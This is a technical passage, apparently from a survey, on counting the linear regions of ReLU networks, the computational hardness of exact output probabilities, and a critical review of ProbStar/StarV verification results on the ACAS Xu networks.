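where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky (1975) and note that no other arrangement of n hyperplanes has more cells.

With 50 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 2,369,936 regions. When n is much larger than d, the last term dominates and the sum is close to n^d/d!, so the count grows roughly as the width raised to the power of the input dimension. Doubling the width to 100 neurons multiplies the count by about 33, close to 2⁵. Keeping 50 neurons and doubling the inputs to ten increases the count far more, to 13.4 billion.

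If d is at least n, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^n, so all activation patterns occur. Small image networks, such as those of Drammis and colleagues, usually have d ≥ n.

The formula can also be used to check enumeration programs. For 16 neurons and five inputs, it gives 6,885 regions. Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87 over their trained networks of this size, so their search probably missed a region in a few runs.

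### The largest possible count in a deep network

Inside one region of the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so they cut that region into at most R(n, d) parts. A network with L layers of n neurons therefore has at most R(n, d)^L regions. For six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, the shape of an ACAS Xu network, this bound is about 1.8 × 10³⁸.

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) bounds the number of regions by n^(dL), up to a constant factor, for a network with d inputs and L layers of width n. With d and L fixed, the bound is still polynomial in the width, but the exponent is now dL. In the ACAS Xu shape the exponent is 30, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by about a billion.

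*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) tightens the bound by tracking how many dimensions remain after each layer. If only three neurons in a layer are active on some region, the layer's output there has at most three dimensions, so later layers can't divide the region as finely as they could with all five input dimensions. This lowers the bound considerably for networks with narrow layers, but not at all for the ACAS Xu shape. With 50 neurons per layer, every case the bound counts has at least 45 active in each layer, far more than the five input dimensions, so the bound is still 1.8 × 10³⁸.

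### Folding the input space

Some networks really do have astronomically many regions. Take one input x between 0 and 1, and let a layer of two neurons compute

g(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2).

This function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. The layer folds the interval in two, so each half maps onto the full range from 0 to 1. If the next layer applies g again, its switching point at 1/2 appears once in each half, at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, and the interval has four regions. Each further layer doubles the number of regions. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 regions, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

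Montúfar and colleagues generalise this to d inputs. They divide each layer of n neurons into d groups, and each group can fold one input into n/d segments. One layer therefore maps (n/d)^d boxes onto the same box, and the last layer's divisions of that box are repeated in all of them. For the ACAS Xu shape, each of the first five layers multiplies the count by 10⁵ and the last contributes 2,369,936 cells, which makes about 2.4 × 10³¹ regions. Serra and colleagues get one more segment from each group, which raises the total to about 2.6 × 10³².

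The maximum for this shape therefore lies between 2.6 × 10³² and 1.8 × 10³⁸, so even a tighter upper bound could not bring the worst case down to a manageable number. Every region of a folding network has positive volume and so survives a sufficiently small change to the weights. A network with random weights can therefore have as many regions as a folding network, though the probability may be minute.

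For a network with a single input and L layers of n neurons each, Serra and colleagues prove that the maximum number of regions is exactly (n + 1)^L when n is at least three. With six layers of 50 neurons, the maximum is about 18 billion.

### The average count

Boris Hanin and David Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random. Their theorem in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* covers networks with N hidden neurons in total, with N at least d. In any sufficiently large cube, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

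(TN)^d / d!.

The constant T depends on how steeply the preactivations change and how tightly the biases cluster. The number of layers doesn't appear explicitly, but it can affect T.

With one input, a new region begins wherever some neuron's preactivation crosses zero, so a network can have many more regions than neurons only if many preactivations cross zero repeatedly. The last layer of the ten-layer folding network has 512 such crossings between 0 and 1, which require slopes above 1,000. A preactivation with moderate slopes could also cross zero often by oscillating slightly around it, but random biases rarely center the oscillations there. In their earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to N.

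The theorem limits the density of regions, not their total number over all inputs. Hanin and Rolnick estimate the total with a heuristic argument. With standard random weights, the boundaries that a later layer adds inside a region have the same statistics as those of the first layer, so each neuron should contribute equally whichever layer it is in. A deep network should then have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons, or roughly N^d/d! for N neurons and d inputs. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about 2 × 10¹⁰.

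Raghu and colleagues seem to find the opposite. When they moved an input along a circular path between two images, the number of neuron switches grew exponentially with depth. But they observed this mainly with bounded activations such as hard tanh, which limits its input to between −1 and 1, and the growth depended on the scale of the weights. ReLU networks respond differently to larger weights. Multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than 1 gives the same regions as keeping the weights fixed and shrinking the biases, by a larger factor in each successive layer. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the scale of the weights had little effect on the number of regions.

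### Counts after training

The theorem does not guarantee that the constant T stays small during training, which could in principle push a network towards folding. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions while networks trained. On two-dimensional slices through the space of handwritten digits, the count started near N²/2, dipped slightly and then recovered.

Other experiments used tasks for which more regions should help. A network with three layers of 32 neurons was trained to memorise random labels for points in the plane. Its expected number of regions at initialisation is 96²/2 = 4,608, and training increased the number by no more than a small constant factor. When there were too many points to memorise, training failed before the number rose further.

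Those experiments used one- and two-dimensional inputs or slices. Gaines and Bi counted all the regions of networks with five inputs, which they trained to separate clusters of points. The table compares their average counts for networks with 16 neurons per layer to the formula for a single layer with the same total number of neurons and to the worst-case bound.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Average count | Single layer of the same size | Worst-case bound |
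|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 32 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.7 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 48 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 64 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The single-layer formula is never off by more than a factor of 1.7, while the worst-case bound for four layers is more than 400 million times too high. L-Index, a much larger network from the Hyperlyve comparison, fits the same pattern. It has one input and 640 hidden neurons in five layers. Its maximum is about 36 billion regions and its average-case scale is 641, but it has only 236 regions on its input set.

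### Six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs

For the ACAS Xu shape, the different counts span 85 orders of magnitude.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Conceivable activation patterns | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper bound for any weights | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| Regions in the best folding construction | 2.6 × 10³² |
| Average-case scale, whole input space | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Regions on one property's input box | about 10⁵ to 7 × 10⁵ |

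The last row comes from runs on trained ACAS Xu networks in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*. One network had 114,155 star sets on the box and another had 679,523. The run on a third had not finished after 48 hours, so higher counts are possible.

The input dimension alone accounts for the drop from 10⁹⁰ to 10³⁸. Fifty neurons have about 10¹⁵ conceivable activation patterns, but in five dimensions their boundaries can form at most 2.4 million cells.

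The upper bound also assumes that all 50 boundaries of each new layer cross every existing region, in general position. In a typical network the regions are already small, so most new boundaries miss any given one. Adding the sixth layer multiplies the average-case count by (300/250)⁵, or about 2.5, but multiplies the upper bound by 2.4 million. This difference in growth accounts for the drop from 10³⁸ to 10¹⁰.

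The remaining factor of 30,000 to 170,000 has several possible causes. The average-case figure covers the whole unbounded input space, but the runs covered only one box. If regions were spread evenly, shrinking all five sides of a box to an eighth of their length would cut their number by a factor of about 33,000. Many neurons are also stable on a small box. The formula gives the observed counts for about 28 to 39 hyperplanes in general position, so the network behaves on this box as if only about a tenth of its neurons mattered. Finally, the average-case scale is only a rough guide to individual trained networks like these.

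These differences determine whether an exact calculation is possible. At the 0.2 milliseconds per region that Hyperlyve took on ACAS Xu, enumerating 680,000 regions would take a little over two minutes and 2 × 10¹⁰ would take about 46 days, while no computer could enumerate 10³².

### What lowers the count

Reducing the number of random inputs helps most, because the input dimension is the exponent. With 300 neurons, the average-case count is about 20 billion for five inputs, 4.5 million for three and 45,000 for two. Inputs with known values should therefore stay fixed, so that the regions lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the input space. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes several methods that count regions only within such slices or along lines.

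A smaller input box contains fewer regions. While the box still contains many regions, halving all its sides divides the count by about 2^d for d inputs, or 32 for five inputs. Once the box is smaller than a typical region, the count approaches 1. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so larger networks need smaller boxes to keep the count low.

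Gaussian inputs are unbounded, but a program can restrict them to a box and keep track of the probability outside it. For five independent Gaussian inputs, a box that extends five standard deviations either side of each mean leaves out a probability of just under 3 in a million. This is negligible for a failure rate of 1%, but it is about a third of a failure rate of 9 in a million.

Stable neurons don't increase the number of regions. Serra and Ramalingam (2020), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, use this to tighten the upper bound for a particular trained network. They also look for neurons that are stable in only part of the input space. For example, a later-layer neuron whose bias is zero or negative is inactive in every region where no active neuron feeds it through a positive weight.

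The same paper offers a way to estimate the count before starting an enumeration, which is useful because exact counting is hard in general. The program adds random parity constraints, each of which requires an even (or odd) number of active neurons in a randomly chosen group. Each constraint eliminates roughly half the remaining patterns. If some patterns usually survive 20 constraints, the network probably has on the order of a million regions or more. Serra and Ramalingam report that this method is considerably faster than exact counting and gives values of a similar order of magnitude.

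Narrow layers also reduce the count, especially near the input. For a network with 784 inputs and 22 neurons in two layers, Serra and colleagues' upper bound is 4,192,510 if the first layer has 18 neurons and the second has 4, but 9,109 if the first has 4 and the second has 18. With four neurons in the first layer, the second layer receives only four numbers, so its boundaries can't divide the input space in more than four dimensions. Serra and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers for each split of the 22 neurons, and the exact counts showed a similar asymmetry.

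In Gaines and Bi's experiments, networks had fewer regions when the same number of neurons was split into more layers. With five inputs, 16 neurons gave 6,885 regions in one layer, about 5,800 in two layers of eight and about 1,200 in four layers of four, though the last figure varied widely between networks. Wang, in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, found the same tendency in random networks with seven inputs and ten neurons. Very narrow layers can also make a network useless. Many of Wang's networks with five layers of two neurons had a single linear region, usually with a constant output.

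Pruning lowers the count if it removes whole neurons. Going from 300 neurons to 200 divides the average-case count by about 7.6 with five inputs. Removing individual weights is less promising because Hanin and Rolnick's bound depends on the number of neurons and allows any pattern of connections between layers. A sparse network therefore doesn't necessarily have fewer regions than a dense one.

Training can also discourage unstable neurons directly by adding a penalty to the loss for each neuron whose lower and upper preactivation bounds on the input box have opposite signs. By the single-layer formula, going from 40 unstable neurons to 30 would reduce the count from 760,099 to 174,437.

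Deleting a neuron that is inactive on the whole box leaves the output there unchanged. Other pruning and a stability penalty produce a different network, which may be less accurate, and the computed probability applies to that network, not the original. Among Serra and colleagues' digit classifiers without very narrow layers, accuracy correlated with the number of regions, but this doesn't show that removing regions causes errors.

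## Can the enumeration be avoided in principle?

No exact method is likely to be fast on every ReLU network, because such a method could also quickly count the solutions of logical formulas, which is believed to take exponential time in general. This limit applies to exact answers in the worst case, so approximate methods, or exact methods on networks with few inputs, may still be fast.

### Finding solutions and counting them

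An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input length. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes a formula such as "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)" true. Checking one assignment is easy, but n variables have 2^n assignments. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

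#P is the class of the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula, and #P-hard is defined in the same way. A count shows whether there is any solution at all, so counting is at least as hard as deciding. It can be much harder. If each worker can do some of the jobs, a fast algorithm can find a way to give every worker a different job, but counting all the ways is #P-hard.

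### Turning a formula into a network

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) build on an earlier proof that yes/no verification is NP-complete. They write true as 1 and false as 0, so "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause (terms joined by "or") becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its terms. This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The network adds up its m clauses, so it outputs m exactly when the formula is true. If inputs can only be 0 or 1 and output m is treated as unsafe, the number of unsafe inputs equals the number of satisfying assignments, so counting unsafe inputs is #P-hard. The problem is also in #P, because running the network checks any single input, so it is #P-complete. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) note in a follow-up that listing all the safe inputs is at least as hard, because the list would also give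 the count.

A probability over continuous inputs needs an extra term. No assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", but the input (1/2, 1/2) still gives the maximum output of 4. Stargalla and colleagues solve this problem with a penalty for inputs far from the corners of the unit cube. A simplified version of their network is

f(x) = 1/2 − Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) − Σ_c ReLU(1 − 2s_c),

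where s_c is the sum of the terms in clause c, and no clause contains the same variable twice. On the unit cube, min(x, 1 − x) equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), so one hidden layer is enough.

The first sum is the distance to the nearest corner, measured by adding up the distances in each coordinate. f can be positive only where this distance is below 1/2. If the corner satisfies the formula, every clause has a term above 1/2 there, so the second sum is zero and f is positive. If the corner violates a clause, that clause's penalty keeps f negative. Each satisfying assignment therefore contributes one simplex of volume 1/(2^n n!), and for uniform inputs

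P(f(X) > 0) = (number of satisfying assignments) / (2^n n!).

For the formula "x₁ or x₂", f is positive on three triangles of area 1/8, at the corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The probability that f is positive is therefore 3/8, and multiplying it by 2² × 2! = 8 gives 3, the number of satisfying assignments. Computing exact output probabilities is therefore #P-hard, even with one hidden layer and uniform inputs.

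### Many regions, or one difficult region

In this construction every piece has a simple volume, and the difficulty is counting the pieces. The network cuts the cube at xᵢ = 1/2 for every i, which alone produces 2^n regions.

Computing the volume of even a single region can be hard. Suppose each neuron of a network computes ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) for some pair of inputs. The region where all neurons are active is defined by comparisons, such as x₁ < x₃ and x₂ < x₃. If the inputs are independent and uniform, all n! orderings are equally likely, so the region's volume is the share of orderings that satisfy the comparisons. With three inputs and the two comparisons above, that share is 2 out of 6, or 1/3. Brightwell and Winkler proved that counting such orderings is #P-hard, which Lovasz and Simonovits (1993) describe as a strong improvement on earlier hardness results for volume.

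One of those earlier results is from *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (Dyer and Frieze, 1988), which shows that computing a volume is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, whether the polyhedron is given by its facets or by its vertices. The permanent is like the determinant without the minus signs. For a matrix of zeros and ones that records which worker can do which job, it is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

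*Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (2026) restates their result for an even simpler shape, a unit cube cut by one inequality a·x ≤ b. Its volume is the output probability of a network with no hidden neurons at all. If all the coefficients are positive, there is a formula:

P(a·X ≤ b) = Σ_v (−1)^|v| max(0, b − a·v)^n / (n! a₁⋯aₙ),

where v runs over the corners of the cube and |v| is the number of ones in v. For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3/2 this gives (9/4 − 1/4 − 1/4)/2 = 7/8, but with 40 inputs the sum has about a trillion terms. If the coefficients are small whole numbers, a program can group the corners by the value of a·v and finish quickly. The hard cases need coefficients with many digits. Small coefficients are no help when there are many inequalities, however, since the comparisons above use only 1 and −1.

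### Predicting the number of regions

Knowing the number of regions before starting an enumeration would be useful, but Stargalla and colleagues prove that computing it is #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. This holds under all six definitions of a region that they compare.

The simple formula for one hidden layer doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that the hyperplanes are in general position. The hard cases include arrangements with one hyperplane xᵢ = xⱼ for each edge of a graph, which all meet along a common line. Each region corresponds to a way to direct every edge without creating a directed cycle. For a triangle, 6 of the 8 ways to direct the edges avoid a cycle, so there are 6 regions, whereas the formula gives 8 for three planes in three dimensions. Counting the ways to direct the edges without a cycle is #P-complete for general graphs.

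Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear region is NP-complete. For networks with three hidden layers, approximating the number of linear regions to within a factor of 2^n is NP-hard, where n is the number of inputs. Both results apply to the four definitions of a linear region that depend only on the network's function, but not to activation regions, which are what an enumeration visits.

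A large or unpredictable number of regions doesn't by itself make the probability hard to compute. The ten-layer folding network from the previous section has 1,024 regions, but each fold turns a uniform input into a uniform output, so P(f > t) is 1 − t for t between 0 and 1.

### Fixing the number of inputs

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that a program can enumerate all full-dimensional activation regions in time n^(Ld), times a polynomial in the size of the network's description, where n is the width, L the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. This is polynomial if both d and L are fixed. The survey *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* explains that triangulation computes volumes in polynomial time in fixed dimension, so for uniform inputs the whole exact calculation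 is polynomial under the same condition.

The exponent Ld can be large, but a better algorithm could reduce it only to a limited extent if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used conjecture is that SAT with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. It implies that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d for a fixed depth L, and at least in proportion to L for a fixed d. Halving the exponent might still be possible, but replacing d with √d would contradict the hypothesis. Each bound holds one of the two numbers fixed, so these bounds alone don't rule out an exponent such as d + L.

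The proof starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. Froese and colleagues build a network with one hidden layer and one input per colour, and represent the nodes with whole numbers such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies an edge. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k nodes exist, and at least 1 lower if they don't.

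These bounds are for deciding whether the output is ever positive, but they also apply to computing exact probabilities. A ReLU network is continuous, so if its output is positive at one point, it is positive on a small ball around that point. Under a density that is positive everywhere, such as a Gaussian, the probability of a positive output is therefore above zero.

If the depth can grow, the problem is hard even with one input. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, store a list of truth values in one number between 0 and 1. They use base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Successive layers then extract the digits. Another part of the network computes an error that is zero only near valid codes.

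They use this method to prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input and four neurons per layer. With one neuron per layer the problem is easy, because the output either never falls or never rises as the input grows. Widths two and three remain open when the input can be any number in the interval. They also prove that counting zeros is #P-complete at width three, but this proof requires the input to be a valid code.

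### Additive and relative error

An additive error of 0.01 means that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true probability. Sampling achieves this with 99% confidence on any network, using only about 26,500 samples. Such an estimate doesn't solve SAT, because the probabilities in the construction above are far too small to detect. With 20 variables, one satisfying assignment contributes a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

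An estimate with a relative error of at most 10% is within 10% of the true value, however small that value is. If the true probability is 0, the estimate must be exactly 0. An algorithm with this guarantee could therefore tell whether a formula has any satisfying assignment, so the problem is NP-hard. It is still NP-hard if the estimate can be off by a factor of 1,000, because the algorithm must still distinguish zero from any positive probability. A randomised algorithm would need to do the same, and researchers think it unlikely that fast randomised algorithms exist for NP-hard problems.

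For one polytope, a linear program quickly determines whether it is empty, so this obstacle disappears. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found a randomised algorithm in 1989 that approximates the volume to any chosen relative error, in time polynomial in the size of the description and in 1/error. Algorithms of this kind work through a series of convex bodies:

1. Start with a ball inside the polytope, whose volume is known.
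2. Enlarge it in stages until it fills the polytope, at most doubling the volume each time.
3. At each stage, use a random walk to generate points in the larger body, and record the fraction that fall in the smaller one.
4. Divide the ball's volume by all of these fractions.

Every true fraction is at least one half, so no step depends on a rare event, even if the polytope fills only a tiny part of the input box.

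Deterministic algorithms are much weaker than randomized ones. According to *A quick estimate for the volume of a polyhedron* (2021), the best general polynomial-time guarantee is an approximation within a factor of n^O(n), where n is the dimension. Better deterministic methods exist for special cases, including the one in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* for a cube cut by a fixed number of inequalities. If a small relative error is acceptable, the main obstacle is finding all the regions that reach the target set, rather than estimating the volume of each one.

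### Can anything beat sampling's convergence rate?

Sampling needs four times as many samples to halve its error. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) shows that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can have a substantially better rate on all ReLU networks, even if it can read every weight. The hypothesis is that trying every assignment is essentially the best way to solve SAT when clauses can be long.

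Their networks have three hidden layers. The output is 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution; otherwise it is 1 on a small box around each satisfying corner. Each box has sides just under 1/2, so the average output is either 0 or at least about 2^−n. Sampling needs about 2^n samples to tell these cases apart, and there are 2^n assignments. A method with a better convergence rate would need far fewer steps than trying every assignment. Their theorem is about the average output, but the same argument works for the probability that the output is positive.

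The average output is easier to compute for networks with one hidden layer, and Feischl and colleagues give a fast method. The average is a weighted sum of the neurons' separate averages, so each neuron can be treated on its own. The probability of a positive output, however, depends on all the neurons together, so it can encode a formula even with one hidden layer.

### What worst-case hardness means for a trained network

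The hard networks in these proofs have weights chosen to encode a formula or a graph. The proofs show that any fast algorithm fails on some networks, but they don't show that a particular trained network is one of them.

Marzari and colleagues tested an exact counter on random networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The counter keeps halving the input box until a yes/no verifier finds each part entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With two inputs it took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours, and with five inputs it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Much of this running time probably comes from the method, although they attribute it to the problem's complexity. Boxes fit a slanted boundary badly, so the counter has to keep splitting along it.

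Hyperlyve takes about 0.2 milliseconds per region on 64 cores. A single layer of 64 neurons, whose region count is a reasonable guide to the average, has 2,081 regions with two inputs, which would take less than a second to enumerate at that speed. With five inputs it has 8.3 million regions, which would take about 28 minutes. With ten it has 184 billion, which would take more than a year, although a bounded input box may contain far fewer.

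## How far have probabilistic star sets been taken?

Tran and colleagues introduced the ProbStar in 2023 and built it into StarV. They have used exact enumeration to compute violation probabilities for trained networks with up to 300 hidden neurons or nine inputs, and for a small network that controls a car's speed. However, some of the published probabilities conflict with each other or with sampling estimates.

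### How a star carries a probability

In a ProbStar, the star's coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution. Tran defines the star's probability as the chance that coefficients drawn from this distribution satisfy the star's inequalities. Affine layers and splits leave the distribution unchanged, and each split divides a star's probability between the two resulting stars.

StarV's exact mode starts with one ProbStar for the whole input box and splits it like any other star. It then adds up the Gaussian probabilities of the pieces that map to unsafe outputs.

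According to Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, the inputs in the main tests are independent. Each input's mean is at the centre of its range, which extends three standard deviations either side.

In the two-input example, this gives a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/6. If outputs above 1/2 are unsafe, two of the four triangles contain unsafe pieces. The piece in the top triangle has probability 0.0077 and the one in the right triangle has probability 0.0021, so the violation probability is 0.0098.

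### Dropping small stars

StarV also has an approximate mode, which computes the probability of intermediate stars and drops those below a threshold without processing the regions inside them. The dropped stars could be safe or unsafe, so the lower bound excludes their probability and the upper bound includes it.

Suppose the two-input example also has the second-layer neuron ReLU(f − 1/2), which turns the two unsafe pieces into separate stars. A threshold of 0.005 drops the smaller star and gives a lower bound of 0.0077 and an upper bound of 0.0098. A threshold of 0.01 drops both stars, which lowers the lower bound to 0 and leaves the upper bound at 0.0098.

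This filter is based only on a star's probability, not on whether the star can reach the unsafe outputs. Dropping a harmless star therefore widens the bounds unnecessarily. A program that first discards stars it can prove safe, as described earlier, loses no precision.

### The ACAS Xu networks

According to *Reluplex* (2017), the developers of ACAS Xu first used a lookup table that took more than 2 GB of memory. They then tried a single neural network and later replaced it with the 45 smaller ones to make lookups faster.

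Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Network 1-6, for example, is for the first option and the sixth value. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the new advice.

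Researchers usually test a few standard properties. Property 2 concerns a distant and much slower aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest (worst) score. Properties 3 and 4 concern an aircraft directly ahead, and require that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score. Each property applies only within its own box of inputs.

### Running times and probabilities

A query checks one property on one network. Tran and colleagues ran 90 queries on unsafe networks in about 24 hours on 16 cores. Each query took between 5 seconds and 2 hours.

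For property 2 on network 1-6, the exact mode produced 376,352 output stars in 1,287 seconds. Of these, 80,621 reached the unsafe outputs, but their total violation probability was only 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, an average of about 10⁻¹⁰ each. NNenum, a yes/no verifier that stops at the first counterexample, showed that the network was unsafe in 1.6 seconds, about 1/800 of the time the exact mode took to compute the probability.

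With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, StarV kept 4,874 stars and finished in 228 seconds, but its bounds on the violation probability were 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.054. The kept stars were 1.3% of the total but held about 95% of the probability in the box. The other 5% accounts for the wide bounds. The threshold was too high for this query because it exceeded the entire violation probability.

Filtering reduced the number of stars by a factor of 77 but the running time by a factor of only 5.6. This may be partly because StarV has to compute probabilities for intermediate stars, which Tran and colleagues acknowledge can be computationally intensive.

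Goubault and Putot list the results that Tran and colleagues published in 2023 for property 2 on nine networks. Times are in seconds, and the threshold is again 10⁻⁵.

| Network | Exact mode | Time | Bounds with filtering | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,424 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.053 | 207 |
| 2-2 | 0.035 | 2,103 | 0.020 to 0.094 | 299 |
| 2-9 | 0.0010 | 4,561 | 0.0003 to 0.107 | 505 |
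| 3-1 | 0.045 | 1,086 | 0.031 to 0.073 | 203 |
| 3-6 | 0.034 | 5,224 | 0.021 to 0.107 | 452 |
| 3-7 | 0.0040 | 2,598 | 0.0023 to 0.075 | 331 |
| 4-1 | 0.0023 | 1,871 | 0.0010 to 0.072 | 305 |
| 4-7 | 0.041 | 3,408 | 0.021 to 0.108 | 419 |
| 5-3 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 419 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.033 | 140 |

All nine networks are unsafe, but their violation probabilities range from about 2 in a billion to 4.5%. Filtering gives useful bounds for network 3-1, whose violation probability is at least 3%, but for network 5-3 its upper bound is 18 million times the exact value.

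Tran and colleagues also tested networks that land a simulated rocket stage, each with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The exact mode took between 25 minutes and 3.6 hours per query. The longest run took more than twice as long as any in the table, although these networks have a third as many neurons. The probability of violating one property was 8 or 9 in 100 million, depending on the network, and the probability of violating the other was zero.

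The choice of threshold matters even more with nine inputs. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the bounds for the rocket networks were 2 to 11 percentage points apart. When Li and colleagues ran the same method with a threshold of 10⁻³, the gap was 36 to 83 points.

### Two queries with known answers

Properties 3 and 4 are much easier to check. Property 3 produced 500 stars on network 1-7, and property 4 produced 471 on network 1-9. Both exact runs took less than 8 seconds, and every star was unsafe.

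The correct totals can be calculated without enumeration. A Gaussian input lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. Property 3 has five random inputs, so its box has probability 0.9973⁵, or 0.98657. Property 4 fixes one input, which leaves 0.9973⁴, or 0.98924. StarV's exact mode returned these two values in the 2025 tests, so every input in each box is unsafe. The values are below 1 only because StarV doesn't divide by the probability of the box.

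These queries also reveal errors in the integration. In 2023, the exact mode gave 0.97687 for property 3, about one percentage point too low. In 2025, the filtered bounds for the same query were 0.98497 and 0.98531, and the correct value lies outside them. StarV estimates the Gaussian integrals numerically, so adding the dropped probability to the upper bound gives a guaranteed interval only if those estimates are accurate.

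### Inputs outside the box

With five random inputs, 1.3% of the Gaussian lies outside the box, where StarV doesn't examine inputs. Tran and colleagues therefore also report a range for the full Gaussian. Its lower end assumes that all inputs outside the box are safe, and its upper end assumes that they are all unsafe. For property 2 on network 1-6, the range is 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0134, so the upper end is about 1,500 times the lower one.

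This range matters only if inputs outside the box can violate the safety requirement. Property 2 applies only inside its box, so 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ is also the violation probability under the full Gaussian. But if outputs must be safe for all inputs and the box is used only to cut off the tails of the sensor noise, the calculation gives only the range.

The Gaussian is a benchmark convention, not a model of real air traffic, and it gives very little weight to the corners of the box. The corner where every input is in the top tenth of its range has a probability of 10⁻⁵ under a uniform density, but about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ under the Gaussian. If a network failed only there, its failure probability would be about 660,000 times lower under the Gaussian.

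### Why does sampling disagree?

Sampling found about 4 violations of property 2 on network 1-6, far fewer than the 91 expected from the exact mode's result. Tran and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The truncation isn't responsible. Sampling only inside the box would raise the expected number of violations from 91 to 92, and samples from outside the box could only add more violations.

The two calculations may have used different standard deviations. If the network fails when one Gaussian input crosses a single threshold, sampling with a standard deviation 13% too small would reduce the expected number of violations from 91 to 4.

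The Gaussian integrals are another possible cause. Accurate integrals over the same regions would give the same total every time, but the exact mode's result for this query has varied. It was 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ in 2023 and 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ in 2025. When Goubault and Putot repeated some of the runs on their own computer, it was 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ with eight cores, 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ with four and 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ with one.

However, all five values are at least 17 times the sampling estimate. Random errors in the integrals would partly cancel, so they can't easily explain this. A consistent upward error of only about 10⁻¹⁰ per unsafe star could explain it. The known errors for property 3 are much larger than that, but they are downward.

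The sampling code could also contain a mistake. Two further tests would help to narrow down the cause:

- Repeat the comparison with a uniform density. The region masses are then volumes, which a program can compute exactly in five dimensions. If the results agree, the regions are probably right and the problem lies in the Gaussian integrals or the Gaussian samples.
- Sample network 3-1, where the exact mode gives a violation probability of 4.5%. With 10,000 samples the standard error is only 0.2 percentage points, so a large difference between the input distributions would probably be visible.

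Another published figure for network 1-6 seems to be a misprint. Li and colleagues list ProbStar bounds that imply a violation probability of at least 0.0028, about 300 times the 2025 value. Their lower bounds on the violation probability for the other eight networks match those from 2023. The lower bound for 1-6 would also match if its decimal point were moved three places to the left.

### Control loops

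In a control loop, the network's output changes the state of a system, and the new state becomes the network's next input. StarV can analyze such a loop if the state changes in discrete time steps according to linear equations. Each step then combines a pass through the network with an affine map, so the resulting states can still be represented as stars.

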